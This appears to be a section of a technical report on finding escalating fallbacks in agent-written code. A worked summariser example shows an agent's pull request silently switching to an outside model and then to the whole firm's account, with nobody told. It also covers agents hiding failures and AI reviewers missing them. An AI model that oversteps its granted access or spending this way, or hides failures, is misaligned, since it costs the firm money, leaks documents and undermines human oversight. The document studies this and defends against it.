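Better instructions may reduce the number of fallbacks that agents write, but some will still reach review. Reviewers will miss them if they follow only the code that runs when nothing fails. They also have to trace what the program does after each failure and write down what it uses at each step.

### Reviewing the summariser

Suppose the agent's change to the summariser arrives as a pull request titled "Make summaries more reliable". The old function used only the firm's own server, and the new one has three paths.

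The reviewer starts by listing every path, including any that the changed lines don't show, such as a gateway's fallback or a library's credential chain. To find these, the reviewer opens the settings of any gateway and checks which keys are on the machine where the program will run.

For each path, the reviewer then records who pays, where the document goes, what triggers the path and who finds out:

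| Service | Credential | Who pays | Where the document goes | Trigger | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's server | `SERVER_KEY` | The firm, as a running cost | The firm's network | Every request | Nobody needs to be |
| Small hosted model | `SUMMARISER_KEY` | The summariser's monthly allowance | An outside company | Any exception from the firm's server | Nobody |
| Large hosted model | `ORGANISATION_KEY` | The whole firm's account | The same outside company | Any exception from the small model | Nobody |

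A reviewer who compares each row with the one above can see two decisions that somebody should have made: whether an outside company may receive the documents, and whether the summariser may use the whole firm's account.

The trigger column shows a fault that is easy to miss in the code. When the summariser reaches its monthly limit, the provider refuses the request, which raises an exception. The program then sends the document to a model that costs ten times as much, using a key without that limit. If the limit were $100, a one-day outage of the firm's server would use it up. For the rest of the month, the 200 or so documents that fail on an ordinary day would cost $20 a day instead of $2.

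"Any exception" also includes the error caused by a damaged document that no model can read. The program would send that document to the outside company twice and could pay 11 cents without getting a usable result.

A reviewer can't fill in every cell from the code. For example, the name `ORGANISATION_KEY` doesn't show which files the key can open, so the reviewer has to ask whoever manages the account. If nobody knows, that is a good reason to hold the change.

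### A corrected version

The simplest repair is to delete both backup paths and show an error when the firm's server is down. But suppose the people responsible for the firm's data and budget agree to use the small hosted model for documents that aren't confidential, up to $20 a day. The code could then be:

```
function summarise(document) {
  try {
    text = ask(FIRM_SERVER, document, SERVER_KEY)
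    return (text, "firm's server")
  } catch (Timeout, Unavailable) {
    if (document.confidential) {
      raise NoSummary("The firm's server is down")
    }
    report("Summariser is using its paid backup")
    text = paidAsk(DAILY_BUDGET, SMALL_HOSTED_MODEL,
                   document, SUMMARISER_KEY)
    return (text, "small hosted model")
  }
}
```

The catch block now handles only outages. A refusal, a damaged document or a misspelt name raises an exception that reaches the caller. `SUMMARISER_KEY` only allows paid calls to one model, and the organisation's key has been removed.

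Like the earlier `paidCall`, `paidAsk` raises an exception rather than exceed the budget. The reviewer should check that the calling code doesn't catch that exception and try another provider.

The function returns the model's name along with the summary, so the screen can show it. It also reports the backup before making the paid call, which leaves a record even if the call fails. If `report` fails, the exception prevents the paid call, which is acceptable for a summary but would be a bad choice for the vaccine alarm.

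At 10,000 documents a day, the corrected version costs about $12 on an ordinary day and at most $30, compared with $1,110 for the original on its worst day. The $20 budget covers 2,000 documents, or nearly five hours of an outage if requests arrive evenly. After that, people get an error until the next day or until somebody raises the limit, and the firm learns from their complaints that its server is still down.

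### Why tests miss the backup path

Passing tests are weak evidence about code that runs only after a failure. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Python and Java, and measured coverage for 1,877 merged ones whose projects the researchers could build and run. Tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 try/catch lines that agents added in Python. In Java, they missed 86.0%, but of only 43 lines.

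In Python, this is partly due to a general lack of testing. Tests also missed 63.1% of the assignments and 73.6% of the calls that agents added. The researchers labelled each line by its innermost construct, so they probably counted a backup call inside a catch block as a call or a return statement. The 81.0% may therefore not include backup calls, but tests missed most lines of those types too.

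Tests written by the agent help less than a reviewer might expect. About half of the pull requests that changed the program's code didn't touch the tests. Among the merged Python changes that did, only 22.5% increased test coverage of the lines the agent wrote. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that ran different code.

A test can also run the backup path and still pass. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied code written by five language models. Even corrected test suites, with inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, caught at most about 30% of the faults. The researchers identified faults by comparing each program's behaviour with that of a reference version. The summariser could pass such a comparison whichever key it used.

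### How many agent changes get human review?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues looked for recorded reviews on 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They found none on 61.4%, reviews by AI agents alone on 22.7%, and visible human participation on 15.9%. They counted silent approvals as no review, so people may have read more of the code than these figures suggest.

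Participation was low for both agents' and humans' pull requests. In repositories that had both, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% of the human comments on humans' pull requests.

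*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February, slightly below the 14% for human-written pull requests.

However, the reviewer is often the person who asked for the change. On average, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% for the authors of human pull requests. Someone who asked for more reliable summaries and gets them has little reason to trace the third path. Bug fixes are a natural place for an agent to add a fallback, and among projects that merged some changes without review, about a quarter of agents' bug fixes got no review.

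More review also takes more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Problems that people notice after merging are more common in agents' work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) traced later repairs to merged pull requests. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times higher for agents. The study covered only fixes made within 30 days, so it would miss a fallback that first runs during an outage six months later.

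### Scanning the code without running it

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. A scanner can trace which lines the program could reach after an exception, then list the services and credentials those lines use. In outline, a rule for escalating fallbacks would be:

```
for each operation that can fail {
  normal = services and credentials it uses
  backup = services and credentials the program
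           can reach only after it fails
  flag everything in backup that isn't in normal
}
```

The scanner has to follow the order in which the code runs. In the original summariser, both catch blocks are empty and the backup calls come after them, so a rule that searched only inside catch blocks would miss the backup calls. But each `return` ends the function when a call succeeds, so a scanner that traces execution paths can detect that the later calls run only after a failure.

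Such a rule can find a new web address, a different key or a call to a listed paid service. It can't find the price of using a key or the key's permissions unless somebody supplies them, because that information is in the provider's systems. It would also miss a gateway that switches to its own key. *AIRA*'s scanner mostly examines one file at a time, so it may also miss a fallback that calls a function in another file.

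False alarms are the main drawback. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from a scanner at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and 328 of them were false. Each alarm typically took developers 10 to 20 minutes to check, so checking the false ones alone would take between 55 and 109 hours.

Combining a language model with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. The methods that used language models cost at most 12 cents per alarm. Those alarms were about three common faults, such as dividing by zero, and the code is usually enough to tell whether such a fault can happen. But whether a second key is acceptable depends on what the firm has approved, so a model given only the code may dismiss a real escalation.

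### Can an AI reviewer do it?

*AIRA* includes a small test of a language model as a reviewer. Parris gave minimax-m2 three files short enough for it to read in full, and compared its verdicts with those of his scanner. The scanner reported 22 failed checks across the files, and the model marked 17 of them as passed, including every one in two of the files. The checks it consistently marked as passed included those for swallowed exceptions and scattered fallbacks.

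Parris interprets this as the model overlooking hidden failures when it reviews code, much as he believes models hide failures when they write it. But nobody independently established which verdicts were right, so some of the 17 may have been false alarms that the model was right to reject. The sample of three files from one company and one model is also too small to support a conclusion about AI reviewers in general.

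Newer tests of code review in general suggest that models can also err in the opposite direction. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models systematically overcorrected when judging whether code met its requirements. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied AI reviewers across 3,109 pull requests and examined 98 that closed without merging after only an AI review. For 12 of the 13 agents that reviewed those 98, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) offers a more realistic test, with 2,269 tasks that follow defects through several rounds of review.

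To test AI reviewers, researchers could plant fallbacks whose prices and permissions they know, along with harmless ones that look similar. In the meantime, a firm could ask an AI reviewer to fill in the table of paths instead of giving a verdict. A person can check the table against the code fairly quickly, and even a cell marked "unknown" is useful. This takes little effort, but the reviewer may still invent an entry or miss a path, and it can't look up a key's permissions without access.

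AI review tools can have fallbacks of their own. *AIRA*'s web scanner first tries a language model, then its fixed rules on the server, then simpler rules in the user's browser. Anyone relying on a clean result should check which of the three methods produced it.

### WASABI and tests that cause failures

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a program responds. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) describes WASABI, a tool that combines fault injection with a language model to find retry bugs. The researchers first studied 70 reported retry bugs in popular Java programs. In about a third, the program retried after errors it should not have, or did not retry when it should have. About another third involved bad timing or limits, and the rest were mistakes in carrying out the retry.

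In one of these bugs, part of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, correctly did not retry after a permission error. But other code sometimes wrapped that error in a more general one, which Hadoop did retry. A refusal could get past the corrected summariser's narrow catch block in the same way if a library reported it as "unavailable", so the reviewer should check how the library reports refusals.

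WASABI works in four steps:

1. It finds retry code, using both CodeQL (a static analysis tool) and GPT-4. The model helps because retry code has no standard form, and names and comments are often the best clues.
2. It runs the project's existing tests to see which ones reach that code.
3. It runs those tests again and raises an exception at each retry location, once in one run and up to 100 times in another.
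4. It reports a bug if the program retries without a limit, retries without a delay, or crashes with a different exception from the injected one.

WASABI also looks for bugs without running the program. It prompts GPT-4 with questions about each file, such as whether the code waits between retries. A separate check looks for errors that the program handles inconsistently. For example, if a program retries an exception in 17 of 20 places, the other three may be mistakes.

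The researchers tried the tool on eight programs and judged each report themselves:

| Method | Reports | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 | 60 |
| Inconsistent treatment of errors | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Total, counting 20 shared bugs once | 191 | 109 | 82 |

GPT-4 and fault injection found largely different bugs. GPT-4 could examine code that no test reached, but it missed 100 retry loops, mostly in large files. Fault injection was more accurate, but the existing tests reached only 135 of the 323 pieces of retry code. Fault injection took about 10 hours for most programs and nearly 20 for the slowest. GPT-4 cost about $8 per program.

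WASABI would probably find no bug in the original summariser. The function tries each model once, so it has no endless loop and no repeated attempts that need a delay. If the firm's server fails, the next model returns a summary and nothing crashes. WASABI doesn't check who paid or which key the program used.

Later work has extended the approach. *Principles and Tool Support for Detecting Latent Bugs in Modern Software Systems* (Stoica, 2025) includes WASABI alongside a tool that uses a language model to help find inputs that make programs slow. A similar tool might look for inputs that make a program expensive, such as documents too long for the small model. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used language models to create faults in the cloud software OpenStack. This reduced the work of designing faults by hand, but the researchers concluded that testers still need realistic workloads and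 rules for judging whether the whole system behaved correctly.

### Recording cost and identity during a failure

For escalating fallbacks, those rules have to cover the calls a program makes as well as its output. A tester can replace each outside service with a stand-in that records requests and returns a prepared answer, which avoids spending money or sending out real documents. A test of the summariser might be:

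```
breakService(FIRM_SERVER, Timeout)
result = summarise(SAMPLE_DOCUMENT)

expect(result.source == "small hosted model")
expect(callsMade == [
  (FIRM_SERVER, SERVER_KEY),
  (SMALL_HOSTED_MODEL, SUMMARISER_KEY)
])
expect(totalPrice(callsMade) <= 2 cents)
```

A second test would replace `Timeout` with `AccessDenied` and check for only one call, followed by an error. A third would make both models fail, which would reveal the call with the organisation's key in the original version. The tester should also try an exhausted budget and a confidential document.

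The recorder has to be outside the program, where it can examine each request and identify the account that sent it. A library such as Microsoft's can change credentials internally, so a recorder that noted only the function's inputs would show the same line of code whichever account was used.

The number of tests grows quickly. If two services can each fail in five ways, there are 25 combinations in which both fail. Somebody also has to keep the list of prices up to date. Even then, a test on a developer's laptop may use different credentials from the real server, and a stand-in won't reveal that the real key has expired. Testing one copy of a program also won't show what happens when hundreds switch to the backup at once, as Amazon's web servers did.

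### Comparing permissions before and after a change

A firm can also compare what a program can do before and after a change. The comparison has to cover the whole program, because a change can add authority without altering any account's permissions.

If P(c) is the set of things a credential c permits, the program's total authority is the union of those sets for every credential it can use:

A = P(c1) ∪ P(c2) ∪ … ∪ P(cn)

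The new authority is whatever A contains after the change that it didn't contain before. For the original summariser, this would include buying any model the provider sells and reading other teams' files. For the corrected version, it would be limited spending on one small model. A reviewer can judge the new authority without understanding the rest of the code.

To set up the comparison, somebody has to match the names in the code to real accounts and give the comparison tool access to the permission records, which are themselves sensitive. Cloud permissions can also depend on group membership or on conditions such as the time of day, so the list may be long and hard to read.

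The comparison can miss credentials that the code doesn't name, such as a developer's login left on the server. It also goes out of date if an administrator later gives one of the keys more access. Repeating the comparison every week with the credentials on the server would reduce both problems. It still wouldn't catch the refund fallback, which skips a control while using the same database account.

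### Languages that reject unauthorised code

Some programming languages can check authority before a program runs. In this approach, a capability is a value that permits a particular action, such as reading a file or using a network connection. Code can perform the action only if it has received that value. For the summariser, the function might start like this:

```
function summarise(document, firmServer) {
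```

If `firmServer` is the only capability the function receives, a call to a hosted model won't compile. To add one, an agent would have to change the function's inputs and the code that calls it. Reviewers could then see the request for more authority in the pull request, outside any catch block.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of this check to code that an agent writes and runs during a task. The system is built on Scala 3, whose optional capture checking tracks which capabilities a piece of code uses. In one example, the agent's code could use a file-reading capability to return text. The compiler rejected a version that returned a function for reading files later, because that function would have kept the capability after the permitted block ended. When the compiler rejects code, none of it runs, and the agent receives the error messages and tries again.

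Agents solved fewer tasks with LACUNA than with ordinary tool calls. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% without it. That gap of 14 percentage points is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. Capability checking may not account for all of it, since the agent also had to write Scala instead of calling tools directly. With a weaker model, the gap was about four points.

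Converting an existing project could also take a lot of work, because its code would have to obtain network and file access through capabilities. Zhao and colleagues also find that code can get around the check by looking up other parts of a program by name while it runs, or by starting a separate program outside the language's control. A stricter compiler setting blocks both methods.

The check doesn't limit spending, so a function with permission to use a paid model could still call it thousands of times. It also doesn't test whether a capability should have been granted. If somebody passes the summariser both hosted models, the compiler will accept the original fallback chain.

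### Alerts when a backup path runs

Some fallbacks will pass every earlier check, so a firm also needs to know when one runs. The corrected summariser sends about 200 reports on an ordinary day, and an operator who got a separate alert for each would soon ignore them.

An alert based on the rate would be more useful. If documents arrive evenly, an average of 1.4 will use the backup every ten minutes. If failures are independent, ten documents would almost never use the backup within ten minutes by chance, but a complete outage would send ten there in about a minute and a half. By then, the firm would have spent 10 cents on the small model.

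A rise in authority needs a stricter rule than a rise in cost. A program should alert somebody the first time its backup path uses an administrator's account, because one request can delete a table or copy a file. The alert should name the program, the old and new credentials, and the error that caused the switch. It shouldn't include the document or the key.

Alerts take time to maintain, and they arrive after the program has started using the backup. The same outage can also stop the alerts, for example if they travel over the network that failed. Causing a failure on purpose every few months would show whether the alerts still reach someone who knows what to do.

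An alert in the program's own code can't report switches that happen elsewhere, such as in Vercel's gateway or Azure's library. The firm needs separate alerts for those, based on the gateway's records and the cloud provider's access log.
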